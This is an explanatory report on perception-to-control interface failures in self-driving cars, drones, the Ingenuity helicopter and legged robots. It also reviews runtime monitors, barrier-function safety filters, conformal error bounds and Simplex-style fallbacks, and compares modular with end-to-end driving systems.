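Companies must file federal reports on individual collisions, but these are of limited use for counting causes because they mainly describe events outside the computer. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces one about a 3 mph collision in San Francisco, with a narrative that covers the traffic light, the lanes and the movements of the two cars. To identify an interface failure, an investigator would also need the detections, tracks, predictions and planned paths from the seconds before impact. Many collisions also begin with another driver's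 mistake, which makes it harder to decide whether the software should have prevented them.

Recalls can't show what share of crashes involve interface failures either. They include faults that caused no crash, and one filing can cover a single collision or 16. Companies and regulators also choose which problems justify a recall, so interface failures may make up a very different share of recalls than of crashes.

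Before driverless services became common, researchers relied on *disengagements*, the occasions when a test car's automation gave up control or its safety driver took over. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) analysed reports that companies had filed in California, covering 144 cars, about 1.1 million miles and 5,328 disengagements. It attributed 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning system, including late decisions.

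That category combines perception with decision-making, so an unknown part of the 64% could be interface failures. A late decision might come from a slow network, stale data or a planner that waited too long. Companies also differed in what they reported, and cautious safety drivers produce more disengagements than relaxed ones. The figures describe test cars from the mid-2010s, and cars without a safety driver can't generate the same kind of data.

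Faults are easier to study in open-source software because anyone can read the code and its repairs. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia et al., 2020) sorted 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware by cause, symptom and component. Apollo combines neural networks with ordinary code (Peng et al., 2020), so errors can occur at many handovers between the two. But a bug count gives equal weight to a fault that appears on every drive and one that needs four rare conditions. It also omits failures like the school-bus case, in which each piece of code may have done what its programmers intended.

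## Incidents in robots, drones and aircraft

Drones and legged robots also use state estimates from cameras and lidar to control their movement, and some of their accidents resemble those in cars. One of the best-documented accidents involved a helicopter on Mars whose vision software used no machine learning.

### Ingenuity's sixth flight

On 22 May 2021, NASA's small helicopter Ingenuity set off to fly 150 m across the Martian surface at a height of 10 m and a speed of 4 m/s. In NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, its chief pilot, Håvard Grip, describes how it navigated. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measured acceleration and rotation, and the software added these up over time to estimate position, velocity and tilt. Small errors add up too, so a downward-facing camera supplied corrections 30 times a second:

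1. The software read the time stamp on each new image.
2. It predicted where rocks, sand ripples and other features from earlier images should appear at that moment.
3. It compared the prediction with the image and used the difference to correct the state estimate.

About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch dropped a single image, and every later image arrived with an inaccurate time stamp. The images were fine, but the software compared each one with a prediction for the wrong moment and corrected for errors that did not exist. For the rest of the flight, the helicopter swung back and forth, at times tilting by more than 20 degrees.

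Grip does not give the size of the timing error. If it was one frame (a thirtieth of a second), the helicopter, flying at 4 m/s, would have moved 13 cm in that time. If it was also tilting at 20 degrees per second, the camera's view from 10 m up would have shifted roughly another 12 cm. Faster swinging would have produced larger false corrections, which probably helped keep the oscillation going.

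Ingenuity still landed safely, about 5 m from its target, and Grip credits two design decisions. The engineers had given the controller ample stability margin to tolerate large errors, including timing errors. They had also programmed the software to stop using camera images in the last part of the descent, to keep the motion estimate smooth. Once the software did so, the helicopter stopped swinging, levelled out and touched down at the planned speed.

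This is a clear interface failure because the navigation software received correct images with the wrong time stamps. In the invented braking example, adding a time stamp was enough to prevent the crash. Ingenuity's images already had time stamps, but the software relied on them even after they became wrong.

### Ingenuity's last flight

Ingenuity's 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to 12 m. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter began its descent after 19 seconds. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. Engineers had designed the system for flat, pebbly ground, but the helicopter was above steep, almost featureless sand ripples. In the most likely scenario, it hit a slope while moving sideways too fast, and the jolt snapped its rotor blades.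 Grip described the root cause as "degraded navigation due to visually bland terrain", possibly combined with the slopes, according to SpaceNews. The investigators had limited data and could not rule out other scenarios.

This system failed when its designers' assumption about the ground no longer held. Although it had not learned from examples, its failure resembles the way a neural network can fail under distribution shift. Unlike many neural networks, software that tracks features has a simple warning sign, because it can count how many features it has found.

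A warning might not have been enough, because without the camera the helicopter had to rely on its IMU for sideways velocity. If its tilt estimate was wrong by 1 degree, the software would have counted a small part of Martian gravity as sideways acceleration, and after 12 seconds its velocity estimate would have been off by about 0.8 m/s. Ignoring the camera removed the source of the error on the sixth flight, but on the last flight the helicopter needed information that the camera could not provide, so the last flight looks more like a perception failure than an interface failure. An early warning could have helped only if the helicopter had been able to act on it, for example by climbing again to look for better ground.

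### Amazon drones that shut down in the air

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has six propellers and, according to the FAA, weighs about 78 lb (35 kg). On 16 December 2024, one was preparing to land at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, when it cut power to its propellers 66 m above the ground and crashed. Four minutes later, a second MK30 cut power at 56 m and also crashed.

According to Bloomberg's review of NTSB documents, in Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), faulty lidar readings indicated that the drones had landed, so the software shut down the propellers. Bloomberg's account adds that a recent software update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. The NTSB's probable cause, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", and does not mention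 rain. The NTSB's final report says there was no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The software update's role is therefore much better established than the weather's.

Bloomberg's sources also pointed to the removal of two metal switches from the MK30's design. On the previous model, the MK27, these switches were underneath the drone and were pushed in when it touched the ground. The MK27's software registered a landing only if at least two of its three sensors, the switches and a lidar, detected one, so a false lidar reading alone could not have shut down the propellers. Amazon called the report misleading. It said it had found other ways to do the switches' job, and that it was irresponsible to assume the old system would have prevented the crashes.

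The crashes closely resemble the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software also treated a false signal as touchdown and shut off the engines. In both cases, a second source of evidence for touchdown could have prevented the shutdown, even with the same faulty sensor. A simpler check might also have worked on the MK30. The software could have rejected a sudden drop in its altitude reading from 66 m to zero as physically impossible. This check would have missed a gradual drift, however, and the public accounts do not describe how the reading fell.

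It is not known whether machine learning contributed. A lidar can measure height without it, but Amazon declined to describe how its altitude sensing works. The company said it paused deliveries in January 2025 mainly because dust in Arizona could also distort altitude readings. It later said the drones now combine several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading can't cause an accident. Deliveries resumed in April 2025.

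### Later MK30 incidents

In another Pendleton test, on 21 February 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone crashed after correctly detecting another drone. Amazon's staff had placed a cart in the delivery area and then flew the second drone above the MK30, which descended to avoid it and hit the cart. After coming to rest on the ground, the MK30 made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) attributes the accident to the MK30's failure to stay clear of an obstacle, but does not say whether it had detected the cart or explain the climb. If the MK30 had detected the cart, its software for avoiding aircraft should have taken the cart into account, and the failure was at the interface. Otherwise, the first impact was a perception failure.

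On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Amazon's ground crew had scanned the area from a rooftop at 6:58 a.m. and found no obstructions. Workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, according to the NTSB record republished by NTSB Reports (2025). The first drone hit it at about 9:49, and the second took off seven minutes later.

The crew's scan was correct when they made it but out of date an hour later, much like a late camera frame, except that the delay was almost three hours. According to WSVN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*, Amazon's review found no fault with the drones or their technology. The company added more inspections for cranes, which suggests it relied on people rather than the drones' sensors to find such obstacles. Yet Amazon advertises the MK30's ability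 to detect and avoid obstacles, and has not explained publicly why neither drone avoided a crane in daylight with 10 miles of visibility. The height of impact is also uncertain. The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, but the crane operator estimated that the drones struck at 150 to 165 feet.

Two other drones hit cables while climbing away from a delivery. In Waco, Texas, in November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable, damaged its propellers and made a controlled landing. In Huntington Woods, Michigan, on 20 November 2026, another struck a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and came down on a neighbour's garage. A witness saw it rise into the wire from directly below. Perception may have failed, since thin cables are hard to detect, but the drones could also have detected the cables while descending and then failed to use that information while climbing. The FAA opened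 an investigation into the Michigan crash. Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage* reports that the NTSB had not decided whether to do the same. After another MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in February 2026, Amazon said it was investigating the cause, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Prime Air drone crashes into Texas apartment building*.

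The accounts of these later incidents do not identify which parts of the drones' perception software are learned, and they do not show that machine learning caused the failures. They do show that failures seen in cars, such as stale information and a manoeuvre to avoid one collision causing another, may also occur in drones.

### When a walking robot's map is wrong

A wheeled robot can usually tolerate small errors in its map of the ground, but a legged robot has to decide where to put each foot. Many legged robots use lidar or depth cameras to build an *elevation map*, a grid that stores the height of the ground in each cell. A conventional controller then chooses footholds on the map and calculates the joint movements needed to reach them.

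An error of a few centimetres in the map can cause a misstep. If the map shows the edge of a stair 4 cm closer than it really is, a foot aimed 3 cm past the edge comes down 1 cm short of it. If the map is 5 cm too high, the foot reaches the planned height without touching the ground, and the robot lurches downwards. Tall grass and soft snow can cause this error because the sensors measure the top of the grass or snow, not the ground that will bear the robot's weight. An error in the robot's estimate of its own position can also shift the whole map. In all these cases, the sensor may be working normally and the controller may place the foot exactly where planned.

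*Learning Robust Perceptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots in the Wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, that reverses the usual arrangement in cars. Conventional geometric methods built the elevation map, and a neural network used it to set target positions for the joints. A conventional motor controller then moved the joints to those positions.

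The researchers trained the network in simulation. A "teacher" network learned to walk with perfect knowledge of the terrain, the friction and the forces on its feet. A "student" network then learned to copy the teacher's actions using only what a real robot can measure, which is a map and the recent motion of its joints and body. The researchers deliberately corrupted the map. In 60% of training runs it had ordinary noise, in 30% it had large offsets like those caused by drift or soft ground, and in 10% it had enough noise to make it useless.

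To copy the teacher under these conditions, the student had to learn when to ignore the map. Its internal estimate of the situation has the form

b = h + α × m

where h comes from the combined history of the robot's motion and the map, m from the current map alone, and α is a set of weights between 0 and 1. The network calculates α at every step. If the feet keep meeting the ground at heights that contradict the map, it can lower α and depend more on h.

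To see how this internal estimate changed, the researchers also trained a decoder to convert it back into terrain heights. When ANYmal stepped on a soft block that looked solid, the estimated ground height dropped after the foot sank in. When it touched a transparent obstacle missing from the map, the estimate rose. With its sensors covered, the robot still climbed stairs, but it could no longer lift its feet in advance. It completed a 2.2 km mountain hike with 120 m of climbing in 78 minutes, close to the 76 minutes suggested for human walkers.

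These results are good evidence that a controller can be trained to cope with a bad map without any improvement to the mapping software. However, the network learned to handle the kinds of map error that the researchers simulated, and other kinds might still mislead it. Touch also corrects the map only after a foot has landed. A robot that can stumble and recover can tolerate that delay, except at the edge of a cliff, but a car has no comparable way to test whether an obstacle is real.

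Later work divided the task between learned and conventional parts in different ways. In *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains Using Egocentric Vision* (2022), Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues dropped the elevation map and trained a network to produce joint positions from depth images. In *ANYmal Parkour* (2024), Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues used a learned perception module to reconstruct obstacles that the sensors saw only partly. In *DTC* (2024), Jenelten, He and colleagues kept a conventional planner that chooses footholds from the map. A neural network trained to follow those footholds keeps the robot upright when the ground is slippery or gives way. Precise foot placement and an accurate map matter more on ground with few safe footholds, such as stepping stones.

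### Factory robots and humanoids

Most of the well-known accidents with industrial robots involved no perception. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) explains that most robot arms carry out programmed movements regardless of what is in the way. At a Ford factory in Michigan in 1979, the arm of a transfer vehicle killed Robert Williams, who had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. Such accidents led to fences, interlocks and other protective measures, and the standard remedy was to keep people away from the robot rather than help it detect them.

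In 2021, a robot that moved aluminium parts at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, pinned a software engineer and dug its claws into the engineer's back and arm. The accident became public in 2023. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) reports that someone had forgotten to switch off one of the three robots on the line. In China in March 2026, a Unitree G1 humanoid hit a child in the face while performing a dance routine. A robot running a fixed routine may not be checking for people at all, so it can hit someone without any error in perception. In a video from a laboratory, a humanoid hanging from a hook began flailing its arms seconds after a technician entered a command. Infobae attributes most documented incidents to technical faults in software or calibration, but gives no sensor data for any of them.

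Sidewalk delivery robots are better candidates for an interface failure because they navigate by their sensors. In March 2026, robots from Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics smashed glass panels at two bus stops in Chicago, according to *من القتل إلى الصفع.. أبرز حوادث روبوتات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an article on the Egyptian news site Masrawy (عبدالرحمن, 2026). Glass is difficult for cameras and lidar to detect, so missed detections are a plausible explanation. The companies said they were reviewing their safety systems, but the article gives no cause, and it isn't clear whether the robots were driving themselves or were controlled by a remote operator.

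Public records from 2025 and 2026 are too sparse to establish any case in which a warehouse robot, robot arm or humanoid caused harm because its conventional motion controller acted on a perception error. Such errors almost certainly happen. If a vision system misplaces a box by 2 cm, even an accurate arm will reach for the wrong spot and may drop or crush the box. Usually only the box is damaged, and the warehouse has no reason to report that to anyone outside.

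### Why robots leave fewer public reports than cars

The difference is largely due to reporting rules. NHTSA's crash reports cover even minor collisions by automated cars. In May 2026, for example, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a shade structure that the wind had blown over. Nobody was injured, but the report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut still gives the car's speed and confirms that the automated system was driving.

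No comparable federal system covers robots in general. US employers must report work-related deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and eye losses to the workplace safety regulator, OSHA. They don't have to report a near miss with a robot arm, or include the robot's sensor data when they report an injury. Many robots also work on private property, where there are fewer witnesses and the owner controls the data.

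The NTSB publishes findings on some drone crashes, but it classed the cable strike in Waco as a "non-action event" and did not investigate. Its final report on the February 2025 drone crash is only five pages long and lacks the kind of moment-by-moment detection record included in its reports on the Tempe crash.

Private databases fill only part of the gap. The Machine Record's entry on the Michigan accident, *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed*, is based on four press reports and no regulator's document. Press reports and viral videos are more likely to cover spectacular events, such as a humanoid hitting a child, than dull ones, such as a warehouse robot stopping for an object that isn't there. They can't show how common interface failures are in robots, or whether learned perception makes them more common.

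## Tests of runtime monitors, safety filters and fallbacks

Engineers who can't rule out perception errors in advance can add protections that work while the machine is running. A *runtime monitor* checks whether the system can trust another component's output. A *safety filter* changes any command that would take the machine out of a set of states its designers consider safe. A *fallback* is a simpler behaviour, such as stopping, that the system switches to when it detects trouble. In simulations these protections prevent many collisions, but most rely on the same perception whose errors they guard against.

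### A trusted controller in reserve

Many of these designs derive from Simplex, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Simplex switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one to combine the features of the first with the safety of the second (Crenshaw 2008).

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a faster one. They can run the fast program, prevent it from adding, deleting or altering items, and check that its output is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

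A control command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell which command is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the trusted controller could still keep the machine stable after the command. In the running example, the trusted controller brakes at 7 m/s² and needs 28.6 m to stop from 20 m/s. If the software checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 m between checks. The main controller can hold 20 m/s while the gap is at least 30.6 m, and below that the trusted controller takes over. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main controller should stay within the limits of a secondary controller based on the 747's well-understood control laws.

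One of the conditions Sha says engineers must verify is that faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the trusted part. Learned perception can easily break this condition. The sorting check uses the list itself, but the car's check uses only an estimate of the car's state. If one neural network supplies the gap to both controllers and to the switch, and overestimates it by 10 m, the trusted controller takes over when the true gap is 10 m shorter than intended.

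### Barrier functions on the running example

Simplex replaces one controller with another, whereas a safety filter can make smaller corrections. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a function h of the machine's state that is zero or more in every safe state. The filter allows only commands that keep h from falling below zero. For a car approaching a stopped vehicle, a suitable function is

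h = gap − v²/2a

This is the distance that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. The filter also limits how quickly h can shrink, so that the car doesn't have to brake fully at the last moment:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Here α is a constant that the engineers choose. When the car brakes at b m/s², h shrinks at a rate of v × (1 − b/a), so the filter requires

b ≥ a × (1 − αh/v)

At 20 m/s with α = 1 per second, the filter requires no braking at a gap of 48.6 m, at least 3.5 m/s² at 38.6 m, and the full 7 m/s² at 28.6 m. If the main controller already brakes at least as hard as the filter requires, the filter does not change its command.

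All this assumes that the estimated gap is correct. If perception can overestimate it by up to 3 m, the car may hit the vehicle at up to 6.5 m/s (23 km/h). Subtracting 3 m from the estimated gap prevents this, but the car then stops 3 m early when the estimate is right. Other errors need separate margins. If the car is travelling at 21 m/s but its estimated speed is 20 m/s, it needs another 2.9 m, and a delay of 0.3 s adds about 6 m.

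*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) does a similar calculation for a warehouse robot. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s and braking of 1.6 m/s², the robot needs 0.95 m to stop with a 0.2 m margin. If a blocked view means that only 0.8 m can be confirmed clear, the robot should not proceed.

No margin helps if the detector never reports the stopped vehicle. The filter then has no gap to subtract 3 m from, or it uses the gap to another vehicle further ahead. A barrier function does not by itself determine whether the state estimate is valid, as Or notes. Although Or runs a company in this field and so has an interest in arguing for extra checks, the point follows directly from the definition of a barrier function.

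### Filters that allow for perception errors

For most machines, the right margin is less obvious than a 3 m gap. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) derives one from the largest possible perception error and how sensitive h and its rate of change are to such errors. Part of the margin grows with the size of the command, because a stronger command has a less predictable effect when the state is uncertain.

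Tests of the method used a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to keep balancing. In one test, the measured tilt was always wrong by 0.2 (about 11 degrees, if the unit is radians). From the same starting point, an ordinary filter let the Segway leave its safe set, while the robust filter kept it inside. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the Segway's position and tilt.

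Both filters used the same perception method, so the ordinary filter's failures count as interface failures. The test with a constant error didn't involve machine learning. The evidence is thin, though, because the paper shows only one run per filter in each test. In the camera test, the error during the robust filter's run reached 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 the filter allowed for, so strictly speaking the guarantee didn't cover that run.

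Dean and colleagues also calculate how much perception error the filter can tolerate in each state, which shows the perception team where it needs the most training images. If the error is larger than that, there may be no command that satisfies the filter's condition. Engineers often let the software relax the condition in that case, with a heavy penalty, but the machine may then leave the safe set.

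### Error bounds from conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* can calculate bounds such as the 3 m and the 0.2 from recorded errors, without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. Suppose engineers record the worst gap error in each of 99 test drives and sort the results from smallest to largest. The worst error in the next drive has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th value, because the new drive is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Correlation between frames within a drive doesn't affect this result, since each drive counts as one example.

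This works only if the new drive is interchangeable with the old ones. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms as things that might change. The controller can also cause a change. With a new margin, the car takes different paths, so its camera views obstacles from different positions and other people react differently.

A car plans around the area a pedestrian might enter, but how the pedestrian moves depends on how the car drives. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Data on people crossing in front of a slow car does not show how they would move if the car accelerated.

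The proposed solution changes the controller step by step. It starts with a safety radius known to be large enough, such as 2 m around the pedestrian's predicted path, and measures how far pedestrians stray from that path. Before each update, it adds an allowance for how much the new plan could alter the pedestrian's path. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the measured radius is 1.2 m, the car's acceleration will change by at most 0.5 m/s², and each 1 m/s² can shift the pedestrian by at most 0.4 m. The next radius is then 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.4 m. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses the same kind of allowance with barrier functions. The method's weakness is that it needs a limit on how strongly people react to the car, the 0.4 m in the example, which would be hard to establish on a real street.

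When the obstacles don't move, engineers can remove the dependence on the controller. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) used an existing neural network that draws three-dimensional boxes around chairs. For each calibration room, they calculated how much the boxes had to grow to cover every chair when viewed from any position in a large sample. Because this is the worst case over those positions, it doesn't matter which of them the robot visits. The robot starts with very large boxes and shrinks them as it sees the room from more angles.

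In 100 new simulated rooms, the share in which the robot mistook part of a chair for free space stayed below the chosen limit at every level tested. With ordinary calibration, which averaged errors over positions, the share exceeded the limit every time. Some of this difference arose because the ordinary method limited the average error rate per view, while the test counted a run as a failure if any view in it was wrong. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the excess came from the controller changing the data.

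Dixit and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot in 30 real arrangements of chairs, and report up to 40% better safety than the alternatives across their experiments. Their guarantee covers only rooms similar to the calibration rooms. It also becomes useless if the network often misses a chair completely, because the boxes around the other chairs would have to grow until they covered the missed one, leaving the robot nowhere to go.

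### Monitors of unfamiliar inputs

A calibrated bound may not hold for an image unlike any in the calibration data, so some systems try to detect such images. One method, a *deep ensemble*, runs several separately trained networks and treats disagreement between them as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

Researchers usually score these monitors by how well they separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that the monitors should be judged by their effect on the whole system. A delivery drone that fails to detect an unfamiliar species of bird far away will probably be fine, but one that misses a nearby tree could crash. A network can also fail on rare inputs from the conditions it was trained for, so unfamiliarity isn't the same as error. They add that a monitor should distinguish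 sporadic errors from those that persist throughout a flight, as when a daytime vision system is used at night.

*ATOM-CBF*, by Kai Yun and Navid Azizan of MIT, describes a safety filter that multiplies an unfamiliarity score by a constant to get the error margin, so the margin grows as the input becomes less familiar. The constant is the largest ratio of error to score in the calibration data after outliers are removed.

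Yun and Azizan trained a network to locate small round obstacles from the lidar scans of a simulated model racing car, then tested it on much larger squares, triangles and stars. The table shows results from 1,000 runs for each filter. The novelty score is the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one.

| Filter | Reached goal | Got stuck | Collided | Novelty score |
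|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% | – |
| Adaptive margin, single-network monitor | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% | 0.956 |
| Adaptive margin, deep ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 0.997 |

The ensemble was better at recognizing unfamiliar inputs, but it made the car nearly useless because its scores rose so sharply that the margin left no way past the obstacle. Choosing a monitor only by how well it recognized unfamiliar inputs would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one. The result also depended on how outliers were handled during calibration. When the researchers kept them, the single-network version reached its goal in only 28.3% of runs.

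There were no collisions in the experiments, but the theory did not guarantee this. The single-network version's margin covered the true distance error only 21% of the time and the direction error 54% of the time. Many of the errors outside the margin evidently did no harm in these runs, but similar errors might in others.

In another test, a simulated four-legged robot used a camera in washed-out light that imitated fog. It collided in 97 of 100 runs when using the ordinary filter and in none when using either adaptive version. The robot had no goal to reach, so standing still would also have avoided every collision. Both tests used a single stationary obstacle, and the network always output a distance and a direction. The network could therefore misplace the obstacle, but neither test covered missing it completely, which no margin can fix.

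### Acting on the riskiest plausible state

A system can correct the estimate before it reaches the controller, instead of widening a margin. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, a second network, which acts as an inverse perception contract, turns the perception model's output into a set of possible true states. The software then passes the most dangerous of these to the controller, for example the one in which the vehicle ahead is closest.

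Yan Miao, Hussein Darir and Sayan Mitra tested this on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in the CARLA driving simulator. They combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but with real detectors it was safe only in the nine with clear skies, though they had deliberately chosen severe rain and fog for the other 45. The correction prevented a crash or lane departure in 33 of those 45, without any change to the detectors.

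How often the correction worked depended heavily on the steering controller. It worked in all 15 unsafe scenarios with a simplified geometric controller, in 12 with the Stanley controller, and in 6 with pure pursuit. All three controllers had been safe with perfect information, so testing them that way would not have revealed the difference.

In the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the set of possible states did not always contain the true one. The set contained the true state 91.2% of the time across the test data, but the proof of safety assumes that it always does. The researchers acknowledge that other ways of learning the set from data would have the same problem. In the scenarios that the correction made safe, the car was on average only 2.8% slower than with perfect perception, so the protection didn't come from constant stopping.

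### Monitors that share a sensor

These methods all use the same sensor data as the perception system they protect. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* gives the example of a pallet that blocks a robot's camera. If the safety layer uses the same camera, it may confirm the perception system's mistake. The suggested remedies are extra sensors, more cautious behaviour when something blocks the view, and physical restrictions on the workspace.

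*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a design with separate sensors for an aircraft that taxis by camera, as in the TaxiNet studies. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the neural network. One adds up GPS velocities, one adds up accelerations from inertial sensors, and one finds the centreline in camera images with conventional image processing. The software uses the monitor with the highest estimated confidence and commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt.

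To test the design, the engineers deliberately trained the network badly. For example, they trained it only on morning images and then ran it at four in the afternoon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe, but gives no figures for failures or needless stops.

The sensors are only partly independent. GPS and inertial sensors still work in the dark, but the camera-based monitor could fail along with the network. The design also uses this monitor to reset the GPS position, so a camera error could spread to the GPS estimate.

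Cofer also asks whether monitors and backups can be easier to verify than the network they check. They probably can on a runway, because the centreline's position is in a database and the monitor only has to detect that the aircraft is approaching the edge, which takes less precision than steering. Cars have no equivalent database of pedestrians' positions, and no simple conventional method finds pedestrians reliably, which is the main reason cars use learned detectors.

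A monitor that shares a sensor with the system it checks can sometimes still catch errors by using independent knowledge. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a consistency check from GPS receivers. The vision system predicts where features of the runway are and how uncertain each prediction is, and the monitor rejects predictions that don't fit the runway's known shape. This check can catch errors caused by poor visibility, even though it relies on the same camera. It would probably not detect that the system had locked on to a neighbouring runway of the same shape.

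### False alarms and unsafe stops

A monitor that runs ten times a second and gives a false alarm in one frame out of 10,000 would interrupt a car about every 17 minutes. Requiring five alarms in a row would eliminate most isolated false alarms but delay a justified response by 0.4 s, or 8 m at 20 m/s. It would do little to prevent false alarms caused by a shadow or reflection that stays in view. Uber's one-second wait before emergency braking was also meant to avoid reacting to false alarms, and it shows how dangerous a delay can be.

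Slowing down is often a better first response than stopping. At 10 m/s, the car in the running example needs 7 m to stop instead of 29 m. Cofer's design includes a slow mode because lower speed shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors more time to improve their estimates. The aircraft can return to normal speed once another monitor detects that the camera images resemble the training data again.

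In the traditional Simplex design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The paper's version can return control to the neural network, and retrains it during operation so that it makes fewer unsafe choices. A permanent switch is simpler to analyse, but a single false alarm would end the car's or robot's normal operation.

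For some machines, stopping is not safe. A Segway falls over if it cuts power to its wheels, and a drone drops if it cuts power to its propellers. Sinha and colleagues point out that even a controlled emergency landing can be dangerous if the drone can't see well enough to avoid a busy road. An aircraft taking off can stop on the runway only until it reaches a certain speed. The right response also depends on what has just happened, as when Cruise's robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

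A fallback therefore has to be safe from the machine's current state, and designers can't always prove in advance that it will be. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup controller with checks during operation, so engineers can use neural networks and other hard-to-verify controllers, even as the backup. In one case study, the design provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

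Checks of this sort still require the positions of the other aircraft. When perception has failed, the fallback has to use whatever information is left. Ingenuity had enough to land safely without its camera at the end of its sixth flight, but not on its last flight. Sinha and colleagues call the problem of certifying monitors and fallbacks together, in a system as complex as a delivery drone, "broadly understudied".

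## Comparing separate modules with end-to-end systems

Monitors and safety filters guard the handover between perception and control. An end-to-end system is meant to remove that handover by using one learned model to turn sensor data into a planned path or commands. Uber's software lost a pedestrian's earlier positions because of a hand-written rule about object classes. A single network doesn't pass classes from perception to control, so it has no such rule.

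### The case for a single model

In early self-driving software, a programmer chose what to record about each vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on. The planner could not recover anything the programmer left out, such as which way a pedestrian's head was turned. Waymo co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that driving is a task where one can't "just enumerate a set of variables". Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, gives the example of a car that could drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid it. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his view that such judgments are hard to code but that a network can learn them from human drivers.

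The other advantage is in training. Engineers usually train a separate detector to match labels, whether or not the labelled objects matter to the car's path. In end-to-end training, they compare the model's path with a human driver's and send a correction, called a gradient, back through the whole network. The correction that reaches the perception layers is a product:

(effect of the path on the driving error) × (effect of perception on the path)

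If missing a distant parked car wouldn't change the path, the second factor is zero and the mistake doesn't affect training. Planner-aware scores are meant to measure the same thing after training. However, a model trained this way learns little about hazards that the human drivers in its data seldom reacted to.

### The case for separate modules

Engineers can inspect and test each stage of a modular system, which also needs less training data than an end-to-end system. Agarwal (2026) lists these advantages for General Motors in *Compound AI* and says the main weakness is that modular systems adapt less well to new places and rare situations.

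The need to prove safety is probably the strongest argument for modules. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* (Topan, Anand and colleagues) gives an illustrative target of at most one fatality per 10 million to 100 million hours of driving. If a system fails once every N hours on average, its chance of driving n hours without a failure is e^(−n/N), which falls to 5% when n is about 3N. Demonstrating a rate of at most one fatality per 10 million hours with 95% confidence therefore takes about 30 million hours without a fatality. A thousand cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years, and the software would have changed by then.

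A separate module can have a smaller testing target than an end-to-end system. In one example, a camera may make one error relevant to lane changes every 10,000 hours, which takes about 30,000 error-free hours to demonstrate. For some requirements, engineers can replay recordings instead of driving again. Topan and colleagues consider replay enough for counting false emergency braking, because any trigger counts as evidence. But testing whether a car avoids collisions at junctions requires a closed-loop simulation, in which other vehicles react to the car.

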